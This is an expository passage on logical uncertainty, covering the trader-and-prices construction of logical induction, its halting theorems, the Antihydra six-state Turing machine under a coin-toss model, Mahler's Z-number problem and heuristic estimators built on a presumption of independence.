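Logical induction meets both demands with one rule about betting. Only an agent that knows everything that follows from its beliefs is safe from every Dutch book, so *Logical Induction* sets a weaker requirement. The agent's credences must protect it from losses that grow without limit, and only against bookmakers who choose their bets with an efficient program. The paper proves that a computer can produce such credences, and that they must become accurate about large families of programs.

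### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent gives every sentence a credence. As in the Dutch book arguments, the credence is the price at which anyone may buy or sell a one-dollar ticket, now called a share, on the sentence. A single program must be able to compute the prices for every day, but it may take longer each day than the day before.

The theorems come from a deductive process, a procedure whose list of proved sentences grows from day to day. For example, on day n the list might contain every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but one whose shortest proof has a billion characters won't appear until day one billion.

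The bookmakers are now called traders. A trader is a program that takes the number n and writes a trading strategy for day n. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices through day n into an order to buy or sell shares. The program must finish within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The order also has to depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader can buy a whole share at 45 cents or less and shrink its order steadily to nothing as the price rises to 50, but it can't jump from buying a whole share to selling one at 50 cents. The method for finding prices depends on this restriction.

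A trader can make a profit without judging whether a sentence is true. If a share of "M halts" costs 40 cents and a share of "it is not the case that M does not halt" costs 45, a trader can buy the first and sell the second. Both shares pay the same amount whether or not M halts, so the trader keeps the 5-cent difference.

### What counts as exploiting the agent

Many bets stay open for a long time, so we need a way to value them before they settle. A world is plausible on day n if it marks every sentence as true or false, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on the deductive process's list true. These worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, since a world stays plausible until the agent has a proof that rules it out. A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash, plus a dollar for each share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus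 a dollar for each such share it has sold without owning.

The trader's net worth is calculated each day in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if, across all these days and worlds, its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and a computable sequence of such prices is a logical inductor.

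Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list of theorems on day 10, the trader can never be down more than $4.50, which is what it has spent by day 9. On day 10 its ten shares, bought for $5, are worth $10 in every plausible world. It gains another 50 cents every day after that, without limit, so it exploits the agent.

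A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. One example is the sentence saying that the 372-state machine that searches for a contradiction in PA halts. If PA is consistent, it neither proves nor disproves this sentence. Suppose the agent prices "it halts" at 20 cents and "it does not halt" at 30. One share of each costs 50 cents in total, but the pair is worth exactly one dollar in every plausible world. A trader that buys a pair every day gains without limit, even though the agent never learns which share pays out.

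The criterion is weaker than the usual rule against Dutch books. An agent can lose money for a million days and still satisfy it, as long as no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount from the agent.

### How a computer finds the prices

The agent doesn't know in advance which of the infinitely many traders will do well, so the algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines them all into one large trader and sets prices to limit that trader's profits.

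1. It lists the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program is efficient, so the list consists of all pairs of a program and a time limit, where the limit is a polynomial in n. If a program exceeds its limit or writes something that isn't a valid strategy, it places no order that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so only n traders are active on day n.
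2. It gives each trader a budget. It makes copies of every trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. A copy places the same orders as the original, but the algorithm scales an order down if it could take the copy further into debt than its budget in some plausible world. For example, suppose a one-dollar copy is already 60 cents down in some world and wants to place an order that could lose another 80 cents there. It has only 40 cents left, so it gets half the order.
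3. It adds all the copies together into a "trading firm", giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The firm as a whole can never be more than 2 dollars down, because the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b is 2.
4. It sets the prices for day n so that the firm's orders that day gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

Suitable prices always exist if the firm's order changes continuously with the price. For a single sentence, we can adjust any price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at that price or subtracting the number it would sell, then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. This adjustment is a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, so it has a fixed point, a price it leaves unchanged. At that price, the firm places no order, buys shares for a full dollar, or sells them for nothing, so it can't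 make a profit. Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result for any finite number of sentences at once. Without continuity, there might be no such price. For example, if the firm bought a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, the adjustment would change every price.

For example, suppose that two traders are interested in "M halts". At a price of p, the first orders 0.1 − p shares and the second orders 0.7 − p, where a negative order means selling. If their weights in the firm are 1/2 and 1/4, the firm orders

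½(0.1 − p) + ¼(0.7 − p) = 0.225 − 0.75p

This is zero at p = 0.3, so the agent's credence is 0.3. At that price, the first trader's part of the firm sells a tenth of a share and the second trader's part buys a tenth. If M turns out to halt, the first loses 7 cents and the second gains 7 cents. If the first trader keeps making this kind of mistake, it uses up its budget and its orders shrink, so later prices move towards the second trader's estimates.

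The exact fixed-point prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm goes through lists of fractions until it finds prices that are close enough. It can check each list because the firm trades only finitely many sentences a day, which leaves finitely many ways to assign true or false to them.

The firm's total gain over all days can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1 dollar. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the prices. Its losses have a limit, so the copy with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades as the trader once the copy starts, and it also gains without limit. The firm receives a fixed fraction of these gains, and its other members can lose at most 2 dollars in total. The firm would then gain without limit too, which is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

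The price-setting step does not use the list of theorems. When the deductive process proves "M halts", the proof affects the algorithm through the traders' budgets, because traders that sold shares in that sentence are now worse off in every plausible world. Traders can also run the deductive process themselves and bet on the results.

### A trader in the digits of pi

Suppose the agent considers a new digit of pi each day and always prices "this digit is 7" at 50 cents. A trader that sells one share a day receives 50 cents and has to pay a dollar if the digit is 7, which happens about once in ten days. It gains about 40 cents a day, or 400 dollars over a thousand settled bets. If the agent cuts the price to 20 cents, the trader still gains about 10 cents a day. If the price stays below 10 cents, another trader can profit by buying. The agent can avoid exploitation only if its price approaches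 10 cents.

This works only if the digits are hard to compute. If the sentence for day n is about the nth digit, a trader has enough time to compute the digit before betting, so the price must approach 0 or 1 instead. *Logical Induction* therefore uses digits at positions that grow extremely fast, and the earlier example of a tower of n tens would also work. It must also assume that these digits are pseudorandom, meaning that a tenth of them are 7s, both in the whole list and in any infinite selection that an efficient program can make, including one that uses the agent's prices.

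But bets on such distant digits take a very long time to settle. After a thousand days, the trader that sells a share every day has almost a thousand open bets. In one plausible world, all the unsettled digits are 7s and the trader has lost about 500 dollars. Its possible loss grows with every new bet, so it doesn't count as exploiting the agent, even though it is likely to make a profit.

The proof uses a more patient trader, which never has more than one share of open bets. Each day it spends a limited time checking whether its earlier bets have settled, and it sells again only when they have. If the price is too high on infinitely many days, this trader gets infinitely many chances to sell, while its open bets can never lose more than a dollar. It would then exploit the agent, so the price can be too high by any given amount on only finitely many days.

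But this may still be many days. If the trader's tenth bet takes longer than the age of the universe to settle, the agent can misprice every digit until then, and the trader will have no chance to bet again.

Waiting also helps with the growing batches of identical outputs described earlier, because a trader that waits for each batch to finish isn't misled by a long run of 1s. *Logical Induction* proves that the price approaches 1/2 in such cases if the outputs look random to every trader that waits in this way.

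### Three theorems on halting

The theorems on halting rest on a more general result called provability induction. In any quickly computable list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If PA disproves every sentence on a quickly computable list, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.

To prove the first part, suppose that the price is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a share on one of these days and wait for the deductive process to list the theorem. The share then pays a dollar, for a gain of at least 10 cents. By repeating this whenever the price is again below 90 cents, the trader makes unlimited gains while never risking more than 90 cents. (In the full proof, the trader buys less as the price approaches 90 cents, so that its orders are continuous.) Since no efficient trader exploits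 a logical inductor, the price is below 90 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other price below a dollar.

Now let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be programs with inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and suppose that an efficient program can write out the nth program and its input. Write Pₙ for the agent's credence on day n. The first theorem on halting is about families in which every program halts:

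If mₙ halts on xₙ for every n, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") approaches 1.

This follows because every true halting sentence has a PA proof, so the sentences form a list of theorems. The programs can take arbitrarily long to run, since only their text has to be quick to generate.

Goodstein sequences, named after the logician Reuben Goodstein, are an example. Each starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Let program n follow the sequence that starts at n and halt when it reaches 0. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed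 in 1982 that PA can't prove this general claim, although it can prove it for each starting number separately. By the theorem, a logical inductor over PA still becomes nearly certain by day n that program n halts, for all large enough n.

The second theorem is about families that provably run forever:

If PA proves for every n that mₙ never halts on xₙ, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") approaches 0.

For instance, let program n search for a contradiction that follows from the first n axioms of PA. PA can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent, but it can prove that any finite number of them are. So PA proves that each of these programs runs forever, and the agent's credence that program n halts approaches 0.

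The third theorem covers programs that never halt, whether or not PA can prove it. Let f be any function that a program can compute:

If mₙ never halts on xₙ for any n, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ within f(n) steps") approaches 0.

PA can disprove each of these sentences by working through f(n) steps of the program, so provability induction applies here too. The sentences are quick to write even if f grows fast, because they contain the definition of f and not the value of f(n). For example, let every program on the list be the 372-state machine, and let f(n) be a tower of n tens. If PA is consistent, the agent becomes nearly certain on day n that the machine won't halt within f(n) steps, although no computer could run even a small fraction of those steps.

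Each theorem would be easy to satisfy alone. An agent could satisfy the first by giving credence 1 to every claim that a program halts, and the third by expecting no program to halt until it had seen that program halt. A logical inductor has to satisfy all three with the same prices. It doesn't have to identify the kind of program family, because a trader that detects the pattern will correct the prices.

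Inductively coherent procedures also become confident of quickly computable lists of theorems, so the three theorems hold for them too. Logical induction does better with families in which some programs halt and others don't. Suppose that 30% of the programs on a list halt within f(n) steps, and that no efficient method of selecting programs finds a group with a different percentage. The price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" then approaches 0.3, by the same argument as for the pi digits. The argument applies only if PA settles every sentence on the list. PA always does so when the time limit is computable, but without such a limit, the list may include programs that never halt and that PA can't prove never halt.

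A logical inductor also learns connections between programs. If PA proves for each n that program A halts on input n whenever program B does, then for large n the price of "A halts on n" can't be much lower than the price of "B halts on n". If it were, a trader could keep profiting by buying the first and selling the second.

### Why the agent never rules out an eventual halt

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor over PA settles on a credence above 0 that the 372-state machine halts, even though it doesn't expect the machine to halt within any stated time.

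The price of "this machine halts" can't approach 0, because another trader could then risk less than a dollar for unlimited possible gains. This trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, so all its purchases together cost less than a dollar. If the price approached 0, the number of shares it held would grow without limit. PA never disproves the sentence, so on every day there is still a plausible world in which the machine halts and each share is worth a dollar. In that world, twenty shares would put the trader more than 19 dollars ahead.

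The trader never needs to collect this money. The machine doesn't halt, so its shares never pay. The shares keep their possible value because PA proves nothing that rules out a "run" longer than any ordinary number, as in the nonstandard models described earlier. If PA did prove that the machine runs forever, the shares would be worthless in every plausible world from then on, and the trader would have lost its dollar.

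The agent's credences then violate Gaifman's condition. On day n, for any computable f, the agent gives hardly any credence to the program halting within f(n) steps, but it still gives some to the program halting later. *Logical Induction* accepts this, since no computable procedure can converge to coherent credences that satisfy Gaifman's condition.

The paper proves only that the remaining credence is at least C/2^k, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. When k is 100, this minimum is less than C/10³⁰, so the remaining credence could be far too small to affect any decision.

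If the agent conditions on PA being consistent, its credence that the machine halts approaches 0, similar to the coherent agent described earlier, whose credence fell to 0. *Logical Induction* proves more generally that conditioning a logical inductor over PA on a sentence B produces a logical inductor over PA with B as an extra axiom.

### Guarantees without a deadline

All these results are about what happens eventually. An agent that has to act today would like to know how long prices take to become accurate, but no program can compute this in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price always stays within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether PA proves a given sentence by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a margin for which the price is still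 too low on some day after the program's deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, for the same reason that the machine's price stays above 0, so the second search succeeds for some small enough margin. The two searches would therefore always decide whether PA proves the sentence, which is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. This argument applies to every logical inductor.

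The construction does limit how much each trader can gain. The firm never gains more than 1 dollar and its other members never lose more than 2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 20 with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is about 6.3 million dollars. If that trader gains at least 10 cents on every settled bet, it can win at most about 63 million bets before the agent stops offering them. This does not limit how many days the agent takes to improve, since each bet may take a very long time to settle.

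Most traders also have numbers much higher than 20. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so if shorter programs come first, a 100-bit program may have a number close to 2¹⁰⁰. The limit on its gains is then about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Different weights could reduce this limit substantially, but it would still be far too large to be useful.

### An algorithm that nobody could run

*Logical Induction* calls its algorithm's running time "abysmal" but gives no definite figure. It calls the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The search for prices shows most of the difficulty. If the firm trades forty sentences in a day, the algorithm has more than a trillion patterns of true and false to check for each list of prices. There are about 10⁸⁰ such lists even if every price is a whole number of cents, and the algorithm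 may need much finer prices.

The paper says the algorithm isn't meant for practical use. It compares logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates on what it sees. No computer can do this, but machine learning now commonly combines many predictors and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Logical induction might be useful in the same way. The paper suggests choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, then using standard numerical methods to find approximate prices. One could also relax the criterion by allowing only traders whose running time grows in proportion to n, or to n². This would make the prices faster to compute, but they wouldn't reflect any pattern that takes longer to detect.

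The comparison with Solomonoff induction is reasonable, since logical induction is at least computable. But it is not evidence that a version using little computation would work, and the paper leaves that to be tested.

### One program on one day

The logical induction criterion alone does not constrain an agent's credence in a particular sentence on a particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because a trader can make only a limited profit from those days. For example, every price on day 23 could be set to 0, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2".

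The agent from earlier has run the five-state machine for 11,000 steps and seen no halt. The machine does halt, so a logical inductor's credence that it halts will eventually approach 1. Until then, the credence could be 0.14, 0.9 or any other probability. With the algorithm described above, it might even be exactly 0, because the algorithm gives a price of 0 to any sentence that the firm isn't trading that day. It could give that price to both "the machine halts" and "the machine does not halt", even though one of them must be true.

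One possible reply uses the observation in *Logical Induction* that a sentence about what a program outputs on input 32 belongs to many lists at once. One list makes the same claim about every input, and another has a claim for each possible output on input 32. An agent that has learned the patterns in these lists will probably have a sensible credence in the sentence. This reply is plausible if the program comes late in a family that the agent knows well, but it helps less with the five-state machine, which may be one of the early exceptions in every list that contains it.

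The agent also can't concentrate on a program that matters to it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, lists among the algorithm's drawbacks that it doesn't "think about what to think about". Someone who wants to know whether one program halts has to wait while the algorithm sets prices for everything else the traders bet on. The algorithm therefore doesn't address Good and Savage's question of when another thousand steps of computing are worth running.

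In *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, Levine (2026) recommends logical induction for an agent that needs a credence about what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available. Logical induction gives the agent a precise way to change its credences as proofs arrive. But the theorems support those credences only if the agent meets a long series of such programs and an efficient method could have generated them, so they don't support its credence about the first program it meets.

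### A criterion for choices instead of prices

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed an alternative called bounded inductive rationality, which deals with decisions directly. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, such as whether to accept a bet on a remote digit of pi. Efficiently computable hypotheses replace the traders, and each can recommend an option and predict a certain reward for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

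Suppose the agent can repeatedly sell a share in "this digit is 7" for 50 cents. One hypothesis recommends selling and predicts an average gain of at least 39 cents. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the agent's tests will confirm this prediction, so the agent can't keep refusing to sell. Another hypothesis that predicts at least 60 cents will repeatedly fall short, and the agent may reject it.

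This agent only has to choose well among its available options, so it doesn't need a probability for every sentence of arithmetic. It therefore avoids the search for those probabilities that makes logical induction so slow. However, it has no general set of credences that would include the probability that some other program halts. Its guarantees are also about the long run, so they don't help with a choice it faces only once.

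## How sure can one be, without a proof, that a program never halts?

The theorems about logical induction cover long families of programs, but people often want to know about a single program they have met only once. One such program is Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine. To find the value of BB(6), one has to know whether Antihydra halts. mxdys, a contributor to the online Busy Beaver Challenge, reported its behavior in June 2024, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found the simple rule behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* still lists the problem as unsolved. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 essentially different six-state machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026.

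This is the whole machine:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, stay in E |
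| F | halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

After 11 steps the tape holds a block of four 1s. The machine then works in rounds, with a second block of 1s to the left of the first. In each round it removes 1s from the right-hand block two at a time and writes three for every pair, so the block grows by about half. If this uses up all the 1s, the machine adds two 1s to the left-hand block. If a single 1 remains, it removes one 1 from the left-hand block, or halts if that block is already empty.

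BusyBeaverWiki gives a short program that does the same thing. Its counter c is the length of the left-hand block, and h is the length of the right-hand block plus 4:

1. Start with h = 8 and c = 0.
2. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
3. If c is −1, halt. Otherwise, multiply h by 3/2, round down, and go back to step 2.

The first values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the first values of the counter are 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9. The program halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values of h as even ones.

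### Why the parities resemble coin tosses

The last binary digit of h shows whether h is even or odd, and the last two digits also determine whether the next value is even or odd:

| Remainder of h divided by 4 | This value | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | even |
| 1 | odd | odd |
| 2 | even | odd |
| 3 | odd | even |

Each of the four possible patterns appears exactly once. Likewise, each sequence of t parities comes from exactly one remainder on division by 2ᵗ. So if the starting number is picked at random from 2ᵗ consecutive numbers, the first t parities behave exactly like t tosses of a fair coin. *A Normality Conjecture on Rational Base Number Systems* (Andrieu, Eliahou and Vivion, 2025) uses this one-to-one match between parity sequences and remainders for the map that rounds up instead of down, which produces the sequence h − 1.

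That much is a theorem. But Antihydra starts from 8, not a random number, and the coin model assumes that 8 gives a typical sequence, which nobody has proved.

### The chance of halting

Let P(n) be the chance, under the coin model, that the counter ever reaches −1 if it is now at n. The next toss takes the counter to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal chance, so

P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2), with P(−1) = 1.

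The counter can fall only one level at a time. Let r be the chance that it ever gets one level below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall three levels, which has chance r³. Therefore r = ½ + ½r³, which rearranges to

(r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0.

The positive solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The counter gains half a point per round on average, so it isn't certain to come back down, which rules out r = 1. To get from n to −1, the counter has to fall n + 1 levels, so P(n) = 0.618ⁿ⁺¹.

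An agent that watches the counter and accepts the coin model would have these credences:

| Turing machine steps | h | Counter | Credence that it halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0 | 0.618 |
| 58 | 12 | 2 | 0.236 |
| 169 | 18 | 4 | 0.090 |
| 419 | 27 | 6 | 0.034 |
| 919 | 40 | 5 | 0.056 |
| 2,128 | 60 | 7 | 0.021 |
| 4,841 | 90 | 9 | 0.008 |

The credence rises once, because 27 is odd. An agent that looked at h as well as the counter would notice this, and its credence would go straight from 0.090 to 0.056.

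Volunteers have now run the short program for 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion. The counter is above 2³⁷, about 137 billion, which is close to what fair tosses would give. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the chance of ever reaching −1 from there is less than 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565.

The Turing machine would need roughly 10^97,000,000,000 steps to get that far. The short program uses a shortcut that the mathematician Greg Kuperberg has written up as code. To run t rounds, it splits h into 2ᵗ × q + s, where s is less than 2ᵗ. The 2ᵗ × q part doesn't affect the next t parities and becomes 3ᵗ × q, so the program only has to run the rounds on s and add the two results. It still has to keep all of h in memory, and after 2³⁸ rounds h has about 161 billion binary digits. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of research in 2025, memory is the main obstacle to going further.

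Blanchard and colleagues give a much weaker bound for Antihydra, 10^−200,000,000, which corresponds to a counter of about a billion. They also give 10^−1,000,000 for a machine called Bigfoot and 10^−400,000 for Hydra, which uses the same rule as Antihydra but starts from 3 and halts if there are too many even numbers. These exponents depend mostly on how far people have run each program.

### Doubt about the coin model

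The bound on Antihydra is only as good as the coin model. Let d be an agent's credence that the model is badly wrong about this machine, and let q be its credence that the machine halts if so. Then

P(Antihydra halts) = (1 − d) × (the coin model's chance) + d × q.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and would give even odds on the program halting if it were. The second term is then 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and the first term affects the total only from about the 28-billionth decimal place. Running the program for another 2³⁸ rounds, with the counter growing at the same rate, would double the exponent in the first term. The total would still be 1 in 2,000 unless the run also reduced the agent's doubt about the model.

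A 50% chance is probably too high, though, because the coin model could be wrong in many ways without the machine halting. If 60% of the tosses came up odd, the counter would still gain 0.2 per round on average, and by the same calculation as before, the chance of halting from its present value would be about 10^−11,600,000,000. For the counter to keep falling, more than two thirds of the values would have to be odd. Even if every value from now on were odd, the machine would need over 137 billion more rounds to halt. So the model would have to fail drastically, after 275 billion rounds in which the odd and even values stayed nearly balanced.

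An agent that takes this into account might set q at 1 in 1,000, which gives a credence of 1 in a million. This is more sensible than 10^−28,723,042,565, but the two numbers used to get it are uncalculated judgments about how likely the sequence is to have some hidden structure.

### Mahler's problem about powers of 3/2

A proof that Antihydra never halts would have to rule out such structure, and a much older problem suggests how hard that is. The sequence h − 1 begins 7, 11, 17, 26, 39, and each term is 3/2 times the one before, rounded up. BusyBeaverWiki explains that, by a method of Andrew Odlyzko and Herbert Wilf, the term after n rounds equals K × (3/2)ⁿ rounded down, where K is a constant of about 7.86. The formula is no shortcut, because the obvious way to find more digits of K is to run the sequence.

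In 1968, Kurt Mahler asked whether there is a positive number ξ for which the fractional part of ξ × (3/2)ⁿ, the part after the decimal point, is below 1/2 for every n. He called such a number a Z-number. If one exists, rounding down each ξ × (3/2)ⁿ gives a sequence that follows the same rule as h − 1. *Up or down at every integer* (2026) proves that, from the first term that is at least 1, no term of this sequence leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the sequence never has two odd numbers in a row. A fair coin tossed forever has probability 0 of never landing heads twice in a row, so the coin model predicts that there are no Z-numbers.

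Mahler proved that there is at most one Z-number between any whole number and the next, and that they are rare if they exist. Artūras Dubickas and Michael Mossinghoff showed by computation that there are none below 2⁵⁷, but whether any exist is still unknown. Antihydra's K is not a Z-number, since its sequence starts with two odd numbers, 7 and 11. Still, if mathematicians can't rule out even this extreme departure from randomness for every starting number, they are far from proving the coin model.

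Andrieu and colleagues conjecture that, from any positive starting number, the terms of the sequence leave every remainder on division by 2ᵏ equally often in the long run, for every k. This is much stronger than the claim that Z-numbers don't exist, and would imply it. To test the conjecture, they computed over 40,000 sequences for 3/2 and other fractions, most of them to 100,000 terms and some to a million. They measured how soon every short pattern appeared and how evenly the patterns were distributed, and compared the results with those for random sequences. The tests supported the conjecture.

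Even a proof of this conjecture would not quite settle whether Antihydra halts. It would show that half the values are odd in the long run, so the counter would eventually grow without limit. But it would not limit how long that takes, and the counter could reach −1 first. Ruling this out would also require a bound on how far the sequence can stray from an equal split between odd and even values after round 2³⁸.

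Mathematicians have proved far less. Stephan (2026), in *Superlinear complexity of the $(3/2)^n$ steering word*, rounds the powers of 3/2 to the nearest whole number and records the adjustment needed at each step, which can take five values. If the fractional parts of the powers come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, as mathematicians expect, this record must contain at least about 1.5ᵏ different patterns of length k, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ for k = 100. Stephan's explicit bound guarantees only 168 patterns of that length. The main theorem, which Stephan also proved in Lean, is that the number of patterns eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of k.

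Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture and is sometimes described as a form of it. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, explains that the two problems look hard for similar reasons but that nobody knows how to get a solution of one from a solution of the other. A closer comparison is the version that multiplies odd numbers by 5 instead of 3. Starting from 7, its values seem to grow forever, but nobody has proved this for 7 or any other starting number.

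### Machines that should halt

The mathematician John Conway coined the word "probviously" for claims that seem obvious from probability but that nobody can prove. Busy beaver researchers say that Antihydra probviously runs forever. bbchallenge also lists several six-state machines that probviously halt, including Lucy's Moonlight, which Racheline discovered in March 2025.

Suppose a machine runs in stages and has a 1/3 chance of halting at the end of each, independent of the other stages. The chance that it is still running after 60 stages is (2/3)⁶⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion. Any constant chance above zero, however small, would make the machine eventually halt with probability 1. But each stage may take enormously longer than the one before. In 2025, Shawn Ligocki used a fast algorithm on one machine from a group of 17 that behave almost identically and probviously halt, and the algorithm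 got through only one more of the machine's long cycles.

Some machines can be proved to halt even though they run for far too long to simulate. The current six-state record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s. Researchers know this because they found rules that let them skip almost all of the run. For the machines that probviously halt, nobody has found rules that let them skip far enough to reach the end.

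If Lucy's Moonlight halts, a proof of this must exist, while Antihydra could run forever without any proof in PA that it does. But the model is open to similar doubt in both cases, because some hidden structure could keep Lucy's Moonlight from ever halting or cause Antihydra to halt.

Researchers give one machine on the list a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of eventually repeating a cycle forever as it moves along the tape.

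### The presumption of independence

The coin model is one example of a heuristic argument, which treats fixed quantities as if they were random. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center tried to find general rules for such arguments. They mainly want to reason about neural networks, for which they expect formal proof to be impossible. They start from the rule that if you know nothing about how two events are related, you should estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying your estimates of their probabilities, then revise the result if you later notice a connection.

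SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into strings of 256 bits. No computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to check whether any of them produces all 0s. But if each input has an independent 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

The presumption of independence can also fail completely. A random number near N has about a 1/ln(N) chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/ln²(N), and there would be infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair.

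The repair is to look for connections and correct for them. Take pairs of the form x and x + 2, such as 11 and 13. For each small prime, we can compare how often it would divide neither number if the two were independent with how often it really divides neither:

| Prime | Divides neither, if independent | Divides neither, in fact | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 |
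| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 |

The corrections get closer to 1 for larger primes, and together they raise the estimate by about 32%. The corrected estimate agrees with the counts so far, though nobody has proved it. For x and x + 1, the same method gives a correction of 0 for the prime 2, which removes the mistaken prediction.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty in such estimates. Even if the model is right, the number of prime pairs may differ from the expected number by chance, and someone may also find a new connection that overturns the estimate. The probability in a heuristic argument covers only chance, so an agent that uses the figure of 10^−28,723,042,565 for Antihydra has to add its doubt about the model separately.

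They want to replace informal judgment with a heuristic estimator. This is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it sees a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and revises it when it gets another argument. They list six properties that it should have:

1. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
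2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
3. If it gets a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
6. If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Even small logical circuits are hard to estimate. One example circuit takes three random input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1. If we treat every step as independent, each intermediate bit is 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 1/4, because the two intermediate bits share an input and so tend to agree. An estimator could track such correlations, but the best method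 Christiano and colleagues found often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

It is also hard to accept good arguments without accepting bad ones. If we treat the primes as a random set but let people condition on any facts about them, someone could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing which facts to use.

Neyman returned to the problem in a thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), looking for a single framework that could make estimates from a very large class of arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The credences in the Antihydra table have a similar property. When the counter is at 6, the credence is 0.034, and the next round will change it to either 0.056 or 0.013. The mean of these is 0.034, so an agent that knows only the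 counter should expect no change on average.

A logical inductor doesn't solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that being shown the argument about prime pairs would not automatically change its credence. It would first have to learn from experience that arguments of this type tend to lead to good predictions.

### When heuristic arguments have been right and wrong

How much an agent should doubt the coin model depends partly on how well similar arguments have done before. Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful test because mathematicians have now proved it. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published a heuristic argument for it in 1971, and Christiano and colleagues work through a standard version.

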